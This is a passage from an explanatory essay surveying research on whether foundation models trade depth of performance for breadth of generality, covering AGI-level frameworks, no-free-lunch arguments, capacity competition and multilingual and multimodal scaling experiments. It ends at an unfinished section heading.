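# Performance and generality in foundation models: the evidence on depth, breadth and their trends

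## What performance and generality mean for a foundation model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and people then use or adapt for many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which gave the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP as examples. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Users could describe a wide range of tasks to it in ordinary language and get passable results, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it for many of them.

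There is no sharp line between broad and narrow training data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes calling data broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which weather data does not. A model can also be judged by its range of uses, which is much narrower for a model that only generates music than for a language model. The paper acknowledges that both criteria may be too vague for a legal definition, but large language models easily meet both.

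Researchers compare foundation models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A raw score means little by itself, so they often compare it with a human baseline, the measured score of a defined group of people on the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting the model with gains from its harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use, but want the human participants to have the same tools. They also want test items kept private, because a system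 trained on the solutions can score well without any general ability.

### Depth and breadth as two axes

"Capable" can mean that a system does a task well or that it does many tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates the two to find a workable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

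Morris and colleagues were responding to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had claimed that the leading language models of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but argued that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet general at a sufficient level of performance. Their matrix therefore combines five levels of performance, plus a level for systems without AI, with two degrees of generality.

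| Level | Performance required | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | no system in 2023 |
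| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | no system in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | no system in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold | no system in 2023 |

AlphaFold is at the bottom of the narrow column because it does a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. ChatGPT is near the top of the general column. Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, models like it were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on factual accuracy. A general rating requires the stated level on most tasks, so these models are rated Level 1. They also appear in the narrow column at Level 2, for the tasks they did well. That grading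 is now three years old. The 2026 follow-up by Burnell and colleagues grades only hypothetical systems, to illustrate its method.

The term "human-level" describes a model's depth only if the group of humans is named. Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues would instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its reference. A program that prepares tax returns might outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample but still perform worse than the median accountant.

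Under this definition, generality depends on a required level of performance. A model's breadth is the range of tasks it can do at that level, so raising the level can only shrink the range. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

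In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to these two columns because generality comes in degrees, and anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know the degree. They propose a scale from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo gets G.1 because it plays one game. A Waymo self-driving car gets G.2 because it handles a bundle of related tasks within one domain. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3 because they operate across several domains that call on different cognitive abilities. G.4 would require ability in most human cognitive domains.

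The objection seems right about the matrix but less so about the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. One weakness of the replacement is that it requires "mastery" or successful operation without setting a percentile, so two models can get the same grade even if one does the same tasks much better. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be an example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but give both models the same generality grade. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the two scales and explain that Morris and colleagues grade minimum performance, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the number and variety of tasks. A useful description of a model needs to cover both how well it performs and how many kinds of tasks it can do.

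### Correlation, breadth and evenness

Suppose three successive models, A, B and C, take the same three tests, each with a maximum score of 100. The figures are invented.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks at 50 or above | Best score minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 50 | 3 | 30 |

Each model beats its predecessor by 20 points on every task, so the scores correlate perfectly across models. A statistician would find one general factor, a single dimension that accounts for the differences between the models. Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one such component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people. But the correlation doesn't measure how much any model can do, and Model A still scores below 50 on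 every task.

At a threshold of 50, model A passes no tasks, B passes one and C passes all three. At 30, B and C both pass every task and look equally broad, while at 80, C passes one task and B passes none. The gap between best and worst task is 30 points for each model, so C is much broader than A but no more even. Perfect correlation doesn't guarantee a constant gap, however. Three models that scored 10/20/5, 20/40/10 and 40/80/20 would also correlate perfectly, but the gap would grow from 15 points to 60.

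*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well on one fitness test tend to do well on others, so a factor analysis would extract a "physical g factor". That would not mean the human body is suited to every physical task.

An average leaves out as much as a correlation does. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, first define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is the mean score with each task weighted by its probability. With equal weights, model C averages 63.3, as would a model that scored 95, 95 and 0. Dhar and colleagues then argue that the mean is insufficient because one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest.

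The 30-point gap also needs careful interpretation, because it assumes that 50 points on one task are worth 50 on another and that the tasks are about equally difficult. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither assumption usually holds. It compares two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One has similar scores on all six (a variance of 0.016), while the other fails two tasks completely (a variance of 0.203) and looks like the specialist. Sorting the problems by difficulty reverses that impression. The agent with uneven scores consistently solves the easy problems and fails on the hard ones, while the agent with even scores fails at every level of difficulty because there is one kind of problem it never solves.

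To fix this, they define generality as solving the whole range of tasks up to some difficulty. If ψ(h) is an agent's success rate on problems of difficulty h, its capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫hψ(h)dh, and generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has Ψ = 5, M = 12.5 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half of all problems at every difficulty from 0 to 10 has the same capability, but M = 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

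Capability and generality showed no fixed relation in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and (normalised) generality was 0.03 among 496 people solving perceptual mazes and 0.36 among 48 people completing letter series. It was 0.92 across groups of humans, monkeys and neural networks recognising objects, though they suspect that the experimental set-up produced this result, and it was negative among 419 programs classifying iris flowers. None of these tests involved a foundation model, and each covered one kind of task, so the results are more relevant to evenness across difficulty than to breadth across domains. Still, they are some evidence against assuming that an agent must lose generality as it becomes more capable.

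### Three readings of current models

Observers looking at the same scores describe foundation models as broad but shallow, deep but narrow, or changing in both breadth and depth. These descriptions lead to different predictions.

If models are broad but shallow, they should pass a low threshold on most tasks and a high threshold on few. The number of tasks passed should fall steeply between the median skilled adult and the 90th percentile. Specialists (systems built or trained for one domain) should also usually beat generalists (systems meant for many). Expert-level results in many unrelated domains would be evidence against this view.

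A model is deep but narrow if it scores at expert level in a few domains, such as mathematics and programming, but below the median skilled adult in most others. Benchmarks that consist largely of mathematics and programming cannot reveal this. Detecting it requires tasks from outside the domains where developers concentrate their training, as well as new problems within them. If small changes to a problem sharply lower the model's score, its expertise in that domain is narrower than it appeared.

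Testing whether performance and generality are both increasing requires comparing a series of models on the same tasks and thresholds. If both are increasing, the number of tasks on which models score at or above the median for skilled people should rise from model to model, and so should the number at or above the 90th percentile. If only the median count rises, the models are becoming competent at more tasks but not excelling at more of them. If only the 90th-percentile count rises, they are improving on tasks they could already do. A model that is broad but shallow today may still belong to a series that is improving in both performance and generality.

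Many researchers call current models jagged, meaning that they do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes systems that are adept at tasks very difficult for individual people and fail on seemingly simple ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it will fail. But an uneven profile is compatible with all three readings. Models A, B and C in the invented table differ greatly in depth and breadth even though they are equally uneven.

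### What "trade-off" can mean

The question of whether greater generality means lower performance can be about training budgets, adaptation or progress over time, and the answer may differ for each.

If two developers use equal computing power to train models of equal size, one on law alone and the other on law and everything else, the general model may do better or worse at law. The result depends on whether training on the other material improves legal work, which researchers call transfer, or worsens it, which they call interference. A fair test keeps computing power and model size equal and compares the two models on legal tasks that neither has seen. Comparing a small legal model with a much larger general one would mix the effect of breadth with the effect of size.

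Adaptation starts from an existing model. If a developer trains that model further on legal documents, for example, its performance in medicine or arithmetic may get worse. Checking for this requires testing the same model before and after the training, both in law and in other domains. A loss in arithmetic would show that this method of adaptation has a drawback, but not that training on law and arithmetic together from the beginning would have led to the same loss.

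Successive models usually differ in budget, data and methods, so depth and breadth can both rise over time even if greater breadth reduces depth at every fixed budget. Suppose a small budget can produce either a legal specialist that scores 70 in law or a generalist that scores 50, and a later budget ten times as large can produce a specialist that scores 90 or a generalist that scores 75 (again, invented figures). The generalist trails the specialist by 20 points at the small budget and 15 at the large one, yet the later generalist beats the earlier specialist at law. A rise in both depth and breadth therefore cannot refute a trade-off at a fixed budget, and evidence of such a trade-off does not imply that general models will stop improving in depth.

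## Theoretical arguments for and against a trade-off

The best-known argument that breadth must reduce depth starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. The theorems concern learners, meaning any procedure that uses data to predict cases it has not seen.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with a learner that predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time, so expecting tomorrow to resemble today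 works no better than expecting the opposite.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the general version. Let d be the training data and Φ the expected error on cases outside d. If every possible target function (every rule linking inputs to correct outputs) is equally likely, then E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B) for any two learners A and B. Under this assumption the training data don't help with unseen cases, because for every function that fits the data and makes A right about a new case, another fits equally well and makes A wrong. The result holds for simple error counting, though not for every way of scoring, and it excludes the cases in d because a learner can memorise them.

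A figure in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) shows a general-purpose classifier that performs moderately on all kinds of problem, with the same total area under its curve as any other classifier. This total covers all possible functions, nearly all of which have no pattern, so it doesn't imply a trade-off between breadth and depth on the tasks people want done. A learner could outperform others on every one of those tasks and still have the same total because it does worse on functions with no pattern.

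Wolpert uses the assumption that all functions are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the real world. His main conclusion is that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more critical of the assumption, which in their view amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept one lesson from the theorem: a learner that uses only data needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference among the patterns that fit the data.

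Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* reports when all algorithms for optimisation (searching for the best solution to a problem) perform equally well on average. If all functions in a set are equally likely, the algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, a set of smooth landscapes fails it because shuffling the heights of a smooth landscape produces noise. Wolpert cautions that this kind of observation is not enough to justify any particular algorithm, since one must also show that the algorithm suits the problems that do occur.

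Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one kind of learner, the neural network, can work in many domains because neural networks are biased towards simple solutions and real data tend to be simple. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more, so data from a uniform distribution are almost always incompressible and contain nothing to learn. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well.

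In one experiment, image-recognition networks were trained on tables of data from areas such as advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel. The networks predicted well even though these "images" had no spatial structure. In another experiment, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

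This is good evidence that one type of learner can suit many domains. It is weaker evidence that a single trained model can, because a network trained on airline delays does not also have to predict advertising clicks. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from running many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

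Wolpert had already answered an earlier argument of this kind. He wrote that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely, so it is consistent with the theorem. He is right, but the theorem then gives little reason to doubt that general systems can work well. It rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem. Whether one learner can be good at law, medicine and programming depends on how much structure those subjects share, which is an empirical question.

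### Competition for capacity

Even if one learning method suits every domain, a single trained model may not have the capacity to learn them all. A model with N parameters of b bits each can store at most N × b bits. Training usually lowers the average error over a mixture of data, so each domain is weighted by its share of the mixture. When capacity is limited, training tends to store whatever reduces the average error most per bit. The model can therefore fail to learn a rare domain at all, even if it could have learned that domain when trained on it alone.

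*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares how a model allocates its limited capacity to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Suppose a share r of the training data is short biographies and the rest is web text. In simplified form, biographies are worth storing when r × v > (1 − r) × w, where v is the reduction in error on biographies from one more unit of capacity and w is the same for web text. Each biography takes about the same capacity to store, so v is steady. But w falls as the model grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns in web text first. With invented figures of 1 for v and 0.5 for w, biographies must make up more than a third of the data before the model should store any. If a larger model brings w down to 0.1, the threshold falls to about 9%.

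Gu and colleagues found such thresholds when they trained models on synthetic biographies mixed with web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10–25% of the data, and improved steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. With the share held fixed, accuracy jumped from near zero to over 60% once models passed a certain size.

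Tasks can share features, which the knapsack comparison leaves out by treating domains as separate items. Suppose law and medicine each need 60 units of capacity and a model has 100. If they have nothing in common, they need 120 units and must compete for the 100. If 30 units serve both subjects (for grammar and reasoning about evidence, say), they need only 90 and both fit. A model with 200 units fits both either way. Sharing also helps when data are scarce, since medical texts can teach a model features it needs for legal work. The same two subjects could therefore interfere in a small model and coexist or help each other in a large one, and only training experiments can show which happens.

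Making models larger ends the competition for capacity only if capacity outgrows what there is to learn. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specialization after Generalization* that capacity has not yet done so, because performance still improves as models get bigger. In their theory, a model represents concepts as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the concepts overlap and the model cannot get all their meanings right at once. Briefly adjusting the model for a single question should help, because the model can then neglect concepts that the question does not involve.

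They tested this on image classification. For each test image, they found the 50 most similar training images and fitted a temporary classifier to those alone. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.6% without any new data. In similar tests on images and language, with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the benefit shrank as models grew. The gain in the first test is small and came from adjusting a simple classifier on top of a fixed image model, but we would expect such a gain if breadth takes up capacity. The result is not evidence for narrow training from the start, because the temporary classifier relied on features learned from broad data.

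### The case for specialists and the case for generalists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research should stop aiming for generality. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by denying that human intelligence is general. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, they argue, and people cannot see how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because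 it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right that people are not universal, but Morris and colleagues' definition of generality does not require universality. A person who can learn plumbing, law and chess has considerable breadth, even if machines are better at chess.

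Their argument against general machines is mainly about resources. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy available for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should do better. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem and interference between tasks that compete for capacity. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

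The resource argument depends on several assumptions about resources. People want a finite set of tasks done, so the share for each task does not approach zero. If the tasks share features, together they need less than the sum of what each would need alone. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and protein folding and laundry have very little. Contract law and tax law have more in common and would be a harder test of their view. The argument also applies only to systems with equal resources, whereas a model that serves many industries may attract much more investment than a model that serves one.

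Whether a general model is cheaper than a set of specialists depends on the cost of running it as well as training it. A general model can learn shared features once, while separate specialists must each learn them again, but its larger size can make each query more expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten specialists cost $10 million each to train and one general model that matches them all costs $60 million. The general model saves $40 million in training, but if each query costs one cent more, that saving is gone after four billion queries.

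Breadth may also have unplanned benefits. A developer cannot build a specialist in advance for a problem that nobody has thought of, and training on one subject may help with another that seemed unrelated. This justifies the cost of breadth only if such transfer happens often enough to make up for the training that never proves useful. Alternatively, a developer could keep a model that adapts quickly and train specialists from it when needed.

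Goldfeder and colleagues favour something close to that alternative. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They recommend self-supervised learning, which uses data without human labels, because fast adaptation requires generic knowledge. They would therefore keep broad training but not require a single system to perform well at everything.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a single system. Some models route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as specialisation inside a model that only seems general, whereas Goldblum and colleagues regard a procedure that picks the best specialist for each problem as one general learner. They calculate that picking the specialist takes surprisingly little data. If a developer chose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, the chosen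 model's error on new data would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Training 100 million models would be prohibitively expensive, but the calculation shows that choosing between specialists need not be the limiting factor. The disagreement matters little to someone who only wants many tasks done well.

### Why competence might stay uneven

Capacity can explain why a model neglects a whole subject, but not why it succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks almost the same. The economist Joshua Gans offers a mathematical explanation in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path that becomes less predictable with distance from a known point. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered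 points, with an average of λ per unit of length. Between neighbouring points it interpolates linearly, which is the best estimate given what it has.

For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle. If the gap has length X, the error is X/4 at the midpoint and X/6 on average. A gap of length 8 has a maximum error of 2 and an average error of 1.33.

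When the known points are scattered at random, the average error is 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap of 1/λ. A task that falls at random on the line is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line, so the average gap around a task is 2/λ. This is the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so a person at a random point on it is on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

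A benchmark would measure this higher error correctly if it had the same mix of tasks that users bring, but would underestimate it if its questions came disproportionately from areas that the AI covers densely.

Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ. Under his formula, each doubling of λ halves the average error, so the error is inversely proportional to scale, although he describes it as falling linearly. The gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average size, because their standard deviation and mean are both 1/λ and the ratio between them is always 1. On a bridge with twice as many supports in the same pattern, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres long, and the longer ones would still make up 80% of the bridge's length.

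The absolute gaps shrink, however. For any fixed tolerance, the share of tasks with an error below it rises towards 100% as λ increases. Such an AI gains both depth and breadth, while its profile remains just as uneven in relative terms.

The model cannot show whether breadth reduces depth, because it leaves out interference by assuming that a new known point never increases the error on any task. Unevenness also persists in the model because new points fall at random. If a developer could space the same number of points evenly, every gap would be 1/λ long and the average error would be 1/(6λ), the same as with twice as many random points. Developers who look for weak spots and collect data to fix them could get part of this benefit.

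In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Patrick Mineault, Thomas Griffiths and Sean Escola argue that models improve where training data and tests are plentiful and lag where they are scarce. Text records what people concluded, but much less often how they noticed a mistake or decided to abandon a failing strategy. The three researchers expect models to be weak at monitoring their own thinking, adapting to changed rules, learning continuously and inferring new explanations from observations. They also expect weaknesses in social and common-sense reasoning and in emotional intelligence.

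For example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro for a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. None could do it reliably in a single attempt, most often because the positions were invalid. In a longer session, the programming agent Claude Code kept using its failing approach despite feedback, although it could have checked the positions with chess software it had already imported. Mineault and colleagues warn that this particular failure may not last, and developers have since released newer models.

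They also classified 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of three leading models. Most of the benchmarks tested abilities such as planning, logical reasoning and working memory, and only two clearly tested the kinds they consider neglected. This supports the claim that developers rarely measure those neglected abilities, but does not show that models lack them.

Their evidence on longer tasks is more direct. They compare a model's time horizons at different success rates. The 50% horizon, for example, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The ratio has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, even though the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from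 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04. As in Gans's model, the level of performance improved greatly while its shape, here the pattern of decline with task length, stayed the same. Mineault and colleagues suspect that models lack the human ability to notice and correct their own errors, but the ratio alone is not enough to establish the cause.

The two explanations make different predictions. If knowledge is scattered at random, weak spots should occur in every subject, and scaling should reduce errors in social reasoning as much as in mathematics. If the cause is a missing training signal, failures should cluster in the neglected abilities and persist when developers add more data of the usual kind. Data on how people think, such as eye movements, brain recordings or spoken commentary on problem-solving, should then help with those abilities in particular. Mineault and colleagues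 suggest collecting about 500 hours of such data as a first test, but acknowledge that it is an open question whether this would work.

Both explanations could be partly right. Gans mentions that the density of known points may vary between areas, which would create persistent weak regions. A missing training signal is one reason why density might be low. Given the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found, these regions could be weaker than their share of the data implies, since a model may learn almost nothing about a rare subject until it passes a certain size. But neither explanation implies that strength in mathematics causes weakness in social reasoning. For that to happen, the two skills would have to compete for capacity, and the size of any loss would depend on the model's size and how many features the skills share.

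## Training experiments on what specialisation gains and costs

Languages are a convenient test of interference and transfer because a researcher can add them to a model's training data one at a time. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy rose between 7 and 15 languages, especially for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15 it fell in all languages, and average accuracy was 67.7% with 100 languages, compared with 71.8% with 7. They called this decline the "curse of multilinguality" and attributed it to competition among languages for the model's capacity.

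To test that explanation, they made the model wider as they added languages. The wider model with 30 languages matched the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 languages still did worse. They blamed the remaining gap on the vocabulary, a list of 150,000 word pieces shared by all the languages. Their final model, with 550 million parameters and 100 languages, was about as good at English as RoBERTa, a strong English-only model of the time.

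### When more languages help

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied the same problem with 774 training runs, using models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. They measured loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Adding languages raised the loss on each language, though less so in larger models. They summarised the pattern in a formula:

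L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponent φ was 0.11, so more languages require more capacity, which shows interference between them. But ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present, which shows transfer.

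According to the formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages at the same loss needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 3.84-fold. Training four single-language models would take four times the compute of training one, almost the same as training the general model. The general model uses more compute per query because it is 1.4 times as large as one specialist, but it is much smaller than the four specialists together.

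These averages combine language pairs with very different results. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained on one language with models of the same size trained half on that language and half on another. A pair scores zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens as the monolingual one to reach the same loss, and below zero if it needs more. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that do not averaged −0.39, so the languages in a typical pair interfered with each other. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but multilingual training hurt performance in English the most. Negative scores are compatible with the data-saving effect in the formula, because these bilingual models had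 no extra parameters to make up for the second language.

### Text, images and sound

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, asked at what size a model stops losing from a second kind of data. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and 5–100 billion tokens. For models trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they fitted

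L(joint) = ½[L(first) + L(second)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where the two losses in brackets belong to separate models of the same size as the joint one, and D is now the total number of tokens. C is the benefit from whatever the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Once C exceeds that cost, the joint model outperforms the separate ones.

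For speech and text, the formula put the crossover at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did cross over. The result is all the more favourable to the generalist because the two specialists had 60 billion parameters between them. But speech and text was the only pair tested at that scale.

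Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more persistent interference. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and audio. Their formula implies that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens, or 5%. Images harmed audio even more, while audio had no reliable effect on text or images.

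Audio lost the most effective capacity. When audio made up 10% of the training data, the model performed on it as if it had only 19% of its parameters. The corresponding figures were 47% for images and 66% for text. A mixture-of-experts model could in principle avoid this loss by reserving different parameters for each kind of data, but Khandelwal and colleagues found no such separation.

The overall result for images combines opposite effects on two tasks. Training on text helped with understanding images (a coefficient of +0.400) but hurt generating them (−0.716). More text may therefore help a developer who wants a model to answer questions about photographs, even though it makes the model worse at producing them.

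The two studies also imply different results for larger models. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, a model that learns text and images together approaches the performance of separate models as it grows, but never overtakes them. Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula includes the shared benefit C, so a sufficiently large joint model outperforms separate models whenever C is positive. Both formulas fit models in the range where interference is shrinking, so whether breadth eventually becomes an advantage or only stops being a disadvantage depends on extrapolation. Khandelwal and colleagues did check their formula on a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and on two text models that they trained further. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the measured ones.

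Studies disagree less about the rate of improvement. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.049, compared with −0.048 for the text-only GPT-3. At either rate, doubling compute reduces loss by about 3.3%. These similar rates do not rule out a constant penalty for breadth.

How data are combined can matter as much as the amount of each kind. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) held the amount of each kind of data fixed and varied the share that came in matched pairs. In one task, a network with 476,000 parameters saw images of digits and heard recordings of digits. Some answers required only the image or only the recording, but one required adding a digit from each and keeping the last digit of the sum. Extra unpaired images and recordings improved the answers that needed only one source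 but did not improve the sum. Paired examples did not help with the sum until there were about 2,900 of them and the network had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats.

A pretrained model with 210 million parameters showed a similar threshold on questions that require comparing two photographs with a sentence. The median threshold was about 2,550 pairs, but it varied widely between runs. These are small classifiers, so the thresholds may not carry over to language models. But the experiments show how a model could be good at two tasks separately and fail completely at a task that combines them. Combined data can also produce large gains. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on speech interleaved with text perform far better than scaling laws for speech alone predict.

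### Adapting a trained model

A developer who wants a specialist model can train one from scratch or take a general model and train it further on specialist data, which is called fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages, using models of 2 billion parameters. The fine-tuned multilingual model performed better at first, but the single-language model trained from scratch overtook it after 144–283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Fine-tuning therefore gave the better model only for developers whose budgets were too small to reach that point. The comparison assumes the multilingual model is already available, so it leaves out the compute used to train it.

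Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language can overwrite what it had learned about others.

Khandelwal and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a text-only model with 8.3 billion parameters on another 50 billion tokens that included images and audio. The model's loss on text jumped and did not settle when only 10 billion of those tokens were text, but it did settle when 40 billion were. In the digit experiment, the order of the data also mattered. When Ma and Narayanan put all the paired examples first, the network learned to add the two digits but had forgotten how by the end of training. Both results suggest that developers can limit forgetting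 by keeping the old material in the training data.

### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

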